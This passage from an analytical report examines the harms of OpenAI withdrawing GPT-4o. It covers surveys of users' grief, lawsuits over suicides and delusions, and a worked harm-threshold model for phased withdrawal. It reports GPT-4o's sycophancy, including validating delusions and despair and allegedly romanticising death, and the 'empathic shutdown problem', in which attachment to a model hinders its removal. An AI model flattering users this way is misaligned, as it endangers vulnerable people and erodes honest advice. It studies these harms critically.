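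The 64% of respondents who expected serious harm were also making a prediction, and people often overestimate how long a bad event will upset them, a tendency psychologists call impact bias. Like the people who posted under #keep4o, respondents may have given strong answers in the hope of saving the model. Some may instead have underestimated how much they relied on it. The 64% figure therefore can't be converted into a number of people who suffered serious harm.

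Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, describe what appears to be a separate survey and give much more detail about its methods. They analysed answers from 645 people recruited in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Both authors disclose that they belong to the campaign, and they prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. They told respondents that the answers would support advocacy and legal analysis, among other things.

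Respondents rated their well-being and functioning from 1 to 10 for three periods: before they used GPT-4o, while they had stable access to it, and after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed it. Those with a disability or health condition reported gaining 4.1 points with GPT-4o and losing 4.1 after August. Those without one reported gaining 3.0 and losing 3.8, which would leave them worse off than before they used it. Changes this large would be remarkable for any treatment, which is a reason to doubt them. Respondents also gave the earlier ratings from memory, during a campaign to keep the model, and while they still had some access to it.

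Duchesne and Xu compare the size of the benefit to that of antidepressants or exercise, but their data can't support the comparison. They found that how much people relied on GPT-4o as an aid accounted for 8.4% of the variation in how much they said they had improved. All of these people used GPT-4o, so the survey has no equivalent of the placebo group in a drug trial.

### After the retirement

Duchesne and Xu sent some respondents a second questionnaire on 2 February 2026, but analysed only replies from before 6 February, a week before OpenAI retired the model. Those replies therefore can't show how anyone fared afterwards. The survey behind the 64% figure can't show this either, because its questions were about the future.

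The accounts from around GPT-4o's retirement are anecdotes. Eastern Eye describes Rae, a woman who began using the model after a divorce and held an online wedding with her chatbot. She saved her last conversations with it and moved to a platform she had created, where the new version seemed different to her, like someone back from a long trip. Her story is consistent with grief, adjustment or both. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, expected some people to grieve but hoped that removing the model might reduce harm.

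The clinical literature covers the use of chatbots much more fully than their loss. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and sorted them into five categories, such as dependence and delusions, none of which is about losing access. They list sudden shutdown among the risks raised in conceptual papers, which discuss possible harms without reporting new data.

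These studies and surveys don't show how GPT-4o's former users were doing by the summer of 2026. Case reports from doctors would help show what a serious reaction looks like, but not how often it happens. Suppose 100,000 people lost a model they used every day, and 1% of them would have relapsed in any given month anyway. A thousand people would relapse in the month after the withdrawal even if it had no effect, and many of them would understandably blame it.

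### Other explanations for the distress

Coincidental relapses are especially likely if the users were already ill. In Duchesne and Xu's sample, 65% of GPT-4o users reported a disability or health condition, and those who did reported nearly three on average. This makes it harder to tell what caused a relapse, but people who were already ill may also suffer most from a withdrawal. *Disrupted Companionship* found no clear difference between events with high and low population vulnerability. That is poor evidence that vulnerable people cope as well as others, because events were rated high only if they directly affected an identifiable group. Removing a general chatbot could get a low rating even if thousands of its users were depressed.

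As with Replika's change in 2023, some of the rise in distress may come from unhappy users who had rarely posted before. The comparison forums don't solve this problem, since a thread about films doesn't show who has joined a forum about Replika. Following the same accounts before and after the event would be a better test but would still miss people who never post.

Forums might also amplify distress. Someone who feels mildly sad may read 50 posts about bereavement and begin to describe the loss in the same way, or may feel worse. But Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe forums as places where people find recognition for a grief that others dismiss. A forum could therefore help its members feel better even while it fills up with sad posts. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same questionnaire to people who use the forum and people who don't.

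Most distress after a loss fades, and the negative slopes fit this pattern, but they could also mean that the most distressed users stopped posting. In events with high relational discontinuity, the odds of anxiety fell by 2.5% a day compared with other events, although anxiety had not clearly risen more in those events to begin with. Anxious users may have left forums that no longer helped them. Two weeks is also very short for studying depression, because symptoms must usually last that long before a clinician can diagnose a depressive episode. The data therefore end at about the point when a relapse could first be diagnosed.

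### How strong the evidence is

The evidence establishes that some people feel intense grief when a company withdraws or changes a chatbot. Researchers have found it on several platforms, in interviews as well as posts, and among people who were not campaigning. This grief can amount to harm, at least for a time, even without a diagnosis.

It is less certain, but still likely, that distress in these communities rises in the first days after a disruption, and that it rises more when users lose something central to the relationship. For most people, the worst of it probably passes within weeks. The evidence for this recovery comes from uncertain estimates of how distress changes over time and from how people usually respond to loss, and it is weakest for suicidal expression.

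Nobody has established whether withdrawing a model increases clinical depression, self-harm or suicide. The existing studies can't rule out a serious effect on a small group, because a few thousand isolated people could relapse without writing any posts. They also can't rule out that nearly everyone who became ill would have become ill anyway. The best available experiment suggests that a short break doesn't harm the social life of the average person who uses ChatGPT mainly for work, and may improve it.

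## The harm of keeping a risky model available

Losing GPT-4o left Mia and Omar worse off, at least for a time. Leo was harmed by continuing to have access to it, because it kept agreeing with him about his secret mission. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that relatives died after conversations of this kind. To compare the two harms, a company would need to know how often continued use of the model harms users, and how much less often the successor would.

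### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable replies.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are mistaken comes largely from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. If users' approval counts for too much, a reply that agrees with a mistaken person can outscore one that corrects them.

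One flattering reply rarely does much damage. Long conversations are riskier because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far. Suppose a user writes that strangers are watching him, and the model treats this as plausible. In his next message he takes it as settled, and the model then continues a conversation in which both sides seem to agree that he is being watched. In the same way, a lonely user could become convinced that her friends will never understand her, or a suicidal user that his situation is hopeless.

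OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the effects of safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The clinical evidence is thinner than the press coverage might suggest. Only seven of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed were mainly about chatbots and delusions, and the reviewers call that literature heavily conceptual. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because becoming psychotic may lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot.

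### The update of April 2025

The clearest example of sycophancy in GPT-4o is the update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

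By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

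The episode weakens any defense of GPT-4o based on how much people liked it, since users also liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days as a possible risk to mental health. But it doesn't show that the #keep4o campaigners were wrong about how GPT-4o affected their own lives. OpenAI had reversed the update more than three months before it removed GPT-4o in August, and the coalition that asked for the weights in 2026 wanted the March 2025 version, which predates the update.

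### How OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o

On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the model had brought "meaningful improvements in areas like avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", but it gave no figure for reliance. In the same sentence, it reported a reduction of more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but this was for non-ideal replies in mental-health emergencies.

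OpenAI published more detail in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025, after an update to GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, some from the updated GPT-5 and some from older models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on the August and October versions of GPT-5.

| Subject of the conversation | Undesired replies from October GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o | August GPT-5: replies that met OpenAI's rules | October GPT-5: replies that met OpenAI's rules |
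|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The emotional-reliance test checks whether a model produces content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence forbid. Because it measures only the replies, users could become just as reliant on a model that passes. The scores don't apply to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their ratings.

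OpenAI also wrote the rules, designed the tests and reported the results. Outside evidence is mixed. Diel and colleagues mention early independent analyses that found risks of harm in the October update. In Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, a small GPT-5 model handled crises better than GPT-4o but was less careful with advice.

These results support replacing GPT-4o in February 2026 much more than replacing it in August 2025. The model that improved on GPT-4o by 42% on emotional reliance didn't exist in August. Users instead got an early GPT-5, and a version from about a week later met OpenAI's rules on reliance only half the time. GPT-4o may have done worse, but the October post doesn't include its score on the automated test.

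### How many users show signs of distress

In the same post, OpenAI estimated how many people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of serious trouble:

- About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

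Platformer applied these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. Adding these figures would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs.

These numbers are estimates of signs that appear in conversations, although campaigners and critics sometimes quote them as if ChatGPT had made that many people ill. They include people who had felt suicidal for a year before mentioning it to ChatGPT, as well as people whose suicidal thoughts began after weeks of replies that validated their despair. They also include people whom a reply persuaded to call a friend. In any group of 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, whatever software they use.

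The estimates are rough even as counts of signs. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warns that a highly accurate test for a very rare condition can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The system will also miss people who hide how they feel. And if different people show these signs in different weeks, a weekly share could greatly understate how many people show them at some point during a year.

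The estimates cover all ChatGPT users at a time when GPT-5 was the default. People who deliberately selected GPT-4o may have been much more attached than average, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates. Diel and colleagues still cited the October estimates in August 2026 and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

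The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and became his "suicide coach". The article describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. In November, two advocacy groups filed seven more suits. Their main claim, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

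In February 2026, a California court combined 12 cases in San Francisco as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the original request to combine them. Five of these are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four of the five allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately encouraging or aiding suicide.

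There is no agreed total of lawsuits for December 2026, partly because people count different things. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more private suits on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. The parents of Bowen Wan also sued in October, alleging that GPT-4o gave her dangerous medical advice. Wan, an engineer, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left the app. With the original 12, these five suits make at least 17, though some of the newer ones are about ChatGPT in general.

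Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight others on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to make users dependent, but their cases cover much more than GPT-4o.

Many of the private plaintiffs treat the model's appeal as a design defect. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that one plaintiff alleges OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement through persistent memory, imitation of human empathy and replies that affirmed users' emotions. Campaigners for #keep4o praised similar qualities. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could not easily have made the model safer for some users without removing qualities that others loved.

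Grief over a withdrawal falls mostly on users, but keeping a risky model available can also endanger people who never used it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate and his have both sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman's allegation that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients.

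### What the courts have decided

The reported rulings are procedural or temporary, and none decides whether GPT-4o caused anyone's death. The February order only put similar cases under shared management. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state court case by Adams's estate was not a reason to dismiss the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. He found the allegations different enough for both cases to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

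The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order restricted only that person's access. A company that can identify the users at risk can take measures like this instead of withdrawing the model, but many people in danger will never come to its attention.

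National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the open question of whether a chatbot is legally a product, since product liability doesn't normally apply to services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, but in a case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. Judges may also have to decide whether free speech law protects a chatbot's output.

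OpenAI disputes the claims. In the Raine case, it argued that any harm resulted at least partly from the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In response to the Wan suit, a spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said that the patient had used a model that OpenAI has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. This seems to imply that retiring the model made ChatGPT safer, although in January OpenAI gave other reasons for retiring it.

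Chat records from the 17 suits over GPT-4o can show what the model wrote to a particular person, and internal documents could show what OpenAI knew. But a complaint presents only one side, and lawyers choose the strongest cases. Even if every allegation were true, the suits would not show how often GPT-4o harmed people, because many victims' families never sue and nobody has counted the users it helped.

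### The death of Austin Gordon

Both sides of the debate over withdrawing models can cite the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024, months before the sycophantic update. Courthouse News reports that he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, and that when he told it he loved it, it said it loved him too. He was in therapy and taking medication when the conversations began to worsen.

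Gordon was reportedly distressed when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. The company restored it within days. In October, according to the suit, ChatGPT romanticised death to him over several weeks and persuaded him that choosing to live was wrong. CBS News reports that one of these exchanges ended in late October, shortly before his death. His former partner, Megan Jones, told his story to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* as a warning to others.

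An opponent of abrupt removal can point to August, when Gordon lost a chatbot he depended on, with no warning or help from OpenAI. If the company had told him weeks ahead and helped him find other support, he might have been less dependent by the autumn. The sudden loss and return could also have strengthened his bond with the chatbot by showing him how much he would miss it.

Someone who opposes reinstatement can point to what happened to Gordon in October. He survived the days without GPT-4o and died less than three months after OpenAI brought it back. If the company had refused to restore the model, he might have grieved and recovered, and the conversations in the complaint might never have taken place.

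Both arguments rely on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Without GPT-4o, Gordon might have had the same conversations with GPT-5 or a rival chatbot, or become suicidal sooner because of the loss. If OpenAI had removed the model more gently, he might have refused the help offered. His earlier mental-health problems make it even harder to say what the chatbot contributed. GPT-4o may not have written every reply, since OpenAI had begun routing sensitive conversations to other models in September. If it did write them all, the routing failed when he was most at risk.

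The public knows about Gordon because he died and his mother sued. If another user became less isolated after losing GPT-4o, or stayed alive because it came back, there would be no court case and probably no article. One death can justify investigating a danger, but deciding whether to remove or reinstate the model requires knowing what happened to its other users.

### Users who say the model kept them well

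Some people say that GPT-4o did for them what Omar's evening conversations did for him. They object that critics judge the model by its worst cases, and that people it helped have no reason to sue. Their complaint is fair, because an avoided suicide leaves no record and a count of deaths will always miss the benefits.

Users' own accounts are the most direct evidence of whether the model is helping, and people usually know a good deal about what helps them. But most of these accounts, including the large gains reported in Duchesne and Xu's survey, come from a campaign to save the model. A sycophantic model could also make people feel better while harming them, by confirming their beliefs. The April update shows that users' approval can't rule this out.

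Research on chatbots in general is more encouraging. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users used language models for mental health, and say that the first systematic reviews and meta-analyses show the models' potential as clinical tools. Those reviews are the best evidence of benefit because they pool many studies rather than rely on the recollections of people who loved one product.

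These studies don't show that GPT-4o was good for people who used it alone at night. They typically involve purpose-built chatbots, extra safeguards or supervision by clinicians, while the reports of serious harm come mostly from unsupervised use of general chatbots. Diel and colleagues call this a "structural mismatch". If a patient does well with a supervised chatbot for a few weeks, we can't predict from that what will happen when Leo talks to GPT-4o for six hours a day.

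A benefit is a reason to keep the old model only if the successor can't provide it. If Omar would stay just as healthy with GPT-5, his good health is a reason to offer him a chatbot, but not to keep GPT-4o.

### Estimating excess harm

Likewise, a model's excess harm is the harm it causes beyond what its replacement would cause to the same users. If GPT-5 would have confirmed Leo's delusion just as readily, replacing GPT-4o would not have protected him.

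For one kind of harm, a simple formula shows what an estimate would need:

$$E = N \times p \times (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}}) \times h$$

Here $E$ is the excess number of people seriously harmed in a week. $N$ is the number of users, and $p$ is the share who have a dangerous conversation that week. The two $q$ terms are the shares of those people who would get a harmful reply from the old model and from the new one. The last term, $h$, is the probability that a harmful reply leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened.

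Suppose a model has 800,000 users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,200 people, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the old model would give 20% of them a harmful reply and the new one 10%, which is close to the relative improvement that OpenAI's clinicians found, replacing the model would spare 120 people a harmful reply each week. If one such reply in 1,000 led to serious harm, keeping the old model would seriously harm about six more people a year. If one in 20 did, it would seriously harm about 312 more a year.

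Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for GPT-4o, or whether both are far off. OpenAI has published $p$ for ChatGPT as a whole, but not for the people who chose GPT-4o. Its tests give the relative difference between the models' replies in unusually hard conversations. It has published nothing on $h$, and there appears to be no public estimate of GPT-4o's excess harm.

The formula is also too simple. It treats harm as the result of a single bad reply, although the lawsuits describe months of conversation. OpenAI calls recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". The formula leaves out people like Suzanne Adams, who can be harmed without using the model. It also assumes that everyone moves to the official successor, but some would go to a rival with weaker safeguards and others would stop using chatbots.

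By late 2025, the alternative to retiring GPT-4o was to keep it and route sensitive conversations to another model, which further complicates the comparison. Routing would have removed much of the excess harm before the retirement if it caught most of the dangerous conversations, but most of that harm could have remained if it missed the slow cases, in which no single message looks alarming.

OpenAI could have measured the difference by randomly giving new users either GPT-4o or GPT-5 and following their health for several months. New users would not be grieving the loss of an earlier model, so a difference between the groups would reflect the models themselves. The results might understate the danger to people who had used GPT-4o for a year, and detecting rare harms would require a very large trial. The company would also need to stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse, and could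 not ethically run it if it already believed GPT-4o was seriously unsafe.

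## How a harm threshold can count the cost of withdrawal

Even with a reliable estimate of GPT-4o's excess harm, OpenAI would have had to decide when to withdraw the model. It could have used a harm threshold, a level of harm above which a company or regulator restricts or withdraws a system. Simple thresholds count the harm of keeping a model but omit the harm of removing it. Adding the harm of removal is easy in theory, and it matters more for how a company withdraws a risky model than for whether it does.

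### Thresholds that count one side

Suppose a regulator requires companies to withdraw any chatbot model that gravely harms more than 2 in 100,000 of its users a month. This one-sided threshold is easy to explain, and a company can't escape it by pointing to its satisfied customers.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses harm thresholds in a computer simulation of how companies, testers and regulators interact. The simulated regulator's response is low, medium or high when the incident rate passes 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes a more refined version for real systems, modelled on how regulators monitor medicines after approval. Independent evaluators would compare each age group with its own baseline, because longer sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents. They would also weight incidents by severity, so one very serious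 case could trigger action when many mild ones would not.

Weighting by severity is a clear improvement on counting incidents, and a regulator could improve the rule further by counting only excess harm. But the rule would still leave out the harm caused by withdrawal, so the result would be the same whether ten people or half a million would grieve for the model.

### How Britain withdrew a painkiller

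Drug regulators have more experience with this problem. Co-proxamol was a British painkiller that combined a low dose of paracetamol with a weak opioid. Each year, 300 to 400 people in England and Wales died after overdoses involving it, about a fifth of them by accident.

The Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Withdrawal of Co-proxamol Products and Interim Updated Prescribing Information* (2005), a letter to doctors, explains why the committee wanted the drug withdrawn. It had found no robust evidence that co-proxamol worked better than full-strength paracetamol, and it could not identify any group of patients for whom the benefits might outweigh the risks. The committee had therefore compared the drug with what patients would take instead and checked whether any group should be an exception.

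Although this reasoning could have justified an immediate ban, the committee advised a phase-out over 6 to 12 months so that doctors could switch patients at their next routine review. Doctors were not to start new patients on the drug, and were to stop giving it to anyone who was under 18, suicidal or prone to addiction. According to The Pharma Letter, the long period was meant to give long-term users time to move to alternatives. In the end, the phase-out lasted almost three years, until 31 December 2007.

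Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2012), in *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales*, counted the deaths from co-proxamol taken without other drugs. There were 230 in 2004, then 157, 81 and 61 during the three years of the phase-out, and 10 in 2010. Over six years, about 600 fewer people died this way than expected from the earlier trend. Deaths from other painkillers did not rise significantly, so few people seem to have switched to overdosing on those. The total number of suicides did not change significantly either, but that estimate, which ranges from 81 fewer suicides a quarter to 104 more, is too imprecise to detect the expected reduction of about 21.

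During the phase-out, 299 people died of co-proxamol poisoning. If an immediate ban had immediately reduced deaths to the levels of 2008 to 2010, about 230 of those people would have lived. The figure of 230 is probably too high, because patients would still have had tablets at home. To judge whether the slower withdrawal was worth the additional deaths, the committee would have needed to know how much pain and disruption it spared everyone else.

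### Adding the cost of withdrawal

A two-sided threshold explicitly compares the harm from keeping a model with the harm from withdrawing it, using the same unit for both. The unit here is one grave harm, such as a death, a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital.

The first part is the ongoing cost of keeping the model for another month:

$$K = N \times (x - b)$$

$N$ is the number of users, $x$ is the monthly rate of excess harm, and $b$ is the benefit that only the old model provides. If $b$ is larger than $x$, users are better off with the old model and there is no harm-based reason to withdraw it.

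The second part is the one-off cost of withdrawing it:

$$W = N \times a \times s \times w$$

Here $a$ is the share of users who are attached to the model, $s$ is the chance that an attached user suffers serious distress when it is withdrawn, and $w$ is the weight of that distress compared with one grave harm. If a month of serious distress is a hundredth as bad as a grave harm, $w$ is 1/100.

### A worked example

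The numbers in this example are made up. A model has 800,000 users. After subtracting the benefits users would lose if it were withdrawn, it causes 2 excess grave harms per 100,000 users a month, so keeping it results in 16 a month.

One in ten users is attached to the model, and a fifth of those, or 16,000 people, would be badly distressed for a month if the company removed it without warning. If each case counts as 1/100 of a grave harm, their distress adds up to the equivalent of 160 grave harms.

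Delaying withdrawal mostly postpones users' distress, because companies eventually retire every model. The company should therefore not keep this one for ten months just because 160 divided by 16 is ten. Doing so would cause 160 grave harms, and the users would still be distressed at the end. A few people will lose interest in the meantime, but others may become more attached, and new users may form bonds if the company still lets them in.

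A delay is therefore worthwhile only if the distress it prevents outweighs the harm it adds. Suppose the company could halve the distress with a taper, a withdrawal in announced stages, and so prevent the equivalent of 80 grave harms. A three-month taper adds 48 grave harms and is worthwhile, but a six-month taper adds 96 and is not. If the weight of a bad month is 1/50 instead, the taper prevents the equivalent of 160 grave harms, and a six-month taper is better than an abrupt removal. The table gives the totals.

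| Plan | Excess harm while waiting | Total, if a bad month has a weight of 1/100 | Total, if it has a weight of 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the model at once | 0 | 160 | 320 |
| Three-month taper that halves distress | 48 | 128 | 208 |
| Six-month taper that halves distress | 96 | 176 | 256 |
| Keep it ten months, then remove it abruptly | 160 | 320 | 480 |

The three-month taper has the lowest total at both weights. A company that wants six months has to show that the extra three would reduce distress further, since it's not enough that six months beat an abrupt removal. In general, the longest taper that is better than immediate removal, in months, is

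$$m = \frac{a \times s \times w \times r}{x - b}$$

where $r$ is the share of the distress that the taper prevents. In the example, $m$ is five months at a weight of 1/100 and ten at 1/50.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, but told users the end date only 15 days in advance. Any excess harm from the model continued during those six months, and users had little time to prepare for a definite end. The delay may still have helped if the newer models had become warmer in the meantime. Some users had probably also guessed that the model would be withdrawn again.

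### How much a bad month weighs

The answer depends heavily on $w$, and 1/100 may give the grieving users' distress too much weight. Suppose every grave harm is a death that takes 40 years, or 480 months, of someone's life. If a month of bad distress is half as good as an ordinary month, the person loses the equivalent of half a month, which is 1/960 of a death. The distress of 16,000 people then counts as about 17 deaths. A taper that halved it would justify only about two weeks of delay.

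A higher weight is easier to defend if most of the grave harms are psychotic episodes from which people recover. A company that combines deaths and temporary illnesses in one total should therefore also report how many there are of each.

The one-off side is incomplete too, because it counts a month of distress but not any suicide attempt the distress leads to. It can also miss people like Omar, who depend on a model without being attached to it. If the withdrawal caused grave harm to one in 1,000 of the 16,000 distressed users, that would add 16 to the one-off harm, as much as keeping the model for a month. If it did so to one in 100, that would add 160. Existing research can't rule out either rate.

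### What 0.1% of users means

To apply this rule to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to start with the number of people who used it. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI gave only a percentage, the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day. News outlets turned this into very different numbers of people:

| Source | Users assumed in total | People still choosing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2026) | 100 million a day | about 100,000 |
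| Eastern Eye | 100 million a week | about 100,000 |
| MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange's news page | 800 million a week | about 800,000 |

Eastern Eye's total looks like a mix-up, because ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The other two totals depend on what OpenAI meant by "users". Because the count is daily, the word most naturally means daily users, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reads it that way. But OpenAI didn't specify, and Fortune's 100 million is an estimate.

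Even a correct daily figure would understate how many people used the model. If 100,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day and each user chose it two days a week, 350,000 people used it in a week.

The percentage is also low partly because free users could not choose GPT-4o. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show and not a strong source, reports that ChatGPT had about 20 million paying subscribers in November 2025. If that is roughly right, between 0.5% and 4% of subscribers chose GPT-4o each day. This is still a small minority, but the 0.1% figure for all users is a poor measure of how many people would have chosen the model if they could.

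The number of users doesn't affect how long a taper should last. $N$ multiplies both the ongoing harm of keeping the model and the one-off harm of withdrawing it, so it cancels out of the formula for $m$. If only 100,000 people used GPT-4o, fewer would be harmed by keeping it and fewer would grieve when it was withdrawn. A usage share of "only 0.1%" is a reason to retire a model because it is expensive to run for so few people, but it isn't evidence that retiring it does less harm than keeping it.

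The people still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 had deliberately avoided newer models for months, so they were probably much more attached than average. If half of them were attached instead of a tenth, and nothing else in the example changed, the longest worthwhile taper would rise from five months to 25.

But people who talk to a model for hours a day may also be at greater risk from it. If their rate of excess harm was also five times as high, the answer would again be five months. Both rates have to describe the same people. Combining an attachment rate from loyal GPT-4o users with a harm rate from all ChatGPT users would make the case for keeping the model look much stronger than it is.

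### Can many small griefs outweigh a death?

The three-month taper in the example is hard to accept when described without the weights. The delay causes grave harm to 48 people so that 8,000 others can avoid a month of distress. Many people would say that no number of such months could justify even one death.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a version of this view in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Most people think it is better to save one person from death than to spare any number of people a very minor harm. But many also think it is better to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than to save one person from death. Voorhoeve's principle, a form of limited aggregation, explains both judgements. It lets smaller harms add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough in comparison.

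Voorhoeve decides which harms are relevant by asking how much priority people may give to themselves. A smaller harm counts if the person facing it could permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Mia probably could not permissibly let a stranger die to spare herself a month of grief. If so, her grief is irrelevant when a life is at stake, even if 16,000 people feel the same. The 160 on the one-off side then drops to zero, and the company should withdraw the model at once.

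This objection is serious, and it may well be right about a model that causes deaths, but it is less decisive when most of the grave harms are not deaths. A month of severe distress could be severe enough to weigh against a psychotic episode that lasts six weeks. Limited aggregation also counts grave harms caused by the withdrawal itself, such as a suicide after a relapse. On this view, a company should worry more about whether a few users will become dangerously ill than about how many will be sad.

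Another possible reply is to look at the risk each user faces in advance. For a randomly chosen user in the example, the three-month taper adds a 6 in 100,000 chance of grave harm and cuts the chance of a bad month from 2% to 1%. A reasonable adult might accept that trade. People often take small risks of death for modest benefits, as when they drive to see a friend.

But the risks aren't spread evenly. Leo faces far more danger than the average user, and he can't weigh it sensibly while the model is confirming his delusions. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, had no say in whether he used ChatGPT. This reply works best for a group of users who understand the risk and mostly bear it themselves.

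Even people who think grief can never outweigh a death should count grief when choosing between equally safe plans. If a company can block the dangerous conversations immediately and phase out the rest over three months, the slower withdrawal spares people distress without causing any deaths.

### Rewarding companies for attachment

The two-sided rule perversely lets a company justify keeping a risky model for longer the more attached its users are. If the attached share in the example rose from 10% to 30%, the longest worthwhile taper would go from five months to 15. A company could then gain ten more months of subscriptions by designing its product to make more users attached.

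Attachment can also make a dangerous model harder to remove under any rule a regulator adopts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* uses the term "empathic shutdown problem" for cases where people who care about an AI companion may be unwilling to shut it down even if they believe it is dangerous. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. The campaigners for GPT-4o would reply that they are defending something that helps them, and a regulator can't tell from the size of the protest which explanation is right.

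A harm threshold should count users' distress in full, because ignoring their attachment would make them suffer for the company's design, but the company should not profit from that distress. A regulator could require the company to close the model to new users during a taper, spend the model's revenue on helping people leave, and finish by a fixed date. The company would then have little reason to prolong the taper. It would still have an incentive to create attachment in the first place, since attached users are profitable until the taper begins.

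The rule's structure also limits the problem. Keeping the model mostly postpones the harm of withdrawing it, so users' attachment can justify a slower withdrawal but never an indefinite delay. If a company claims its users are too fragile to lose the model, that is a reason to start helping them now.

### Deciding without knowing the numbers

A more practical objection is that nobody knows what values to put into the formulas. Research on ongoing harm is growing, but most of it does not measure the monthly rate.

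*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), for example, looks for eight behaviours in chatbots' replies that researchers have linked to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. These behaviours are useful measures partly because a researcher can detect each one in a single reply, but they don't show how many people were harmed. Some may also increase users' attachment, in which case a model that often showed them would score badly both for the harm of keeping it and for the harm of withdrawing it.

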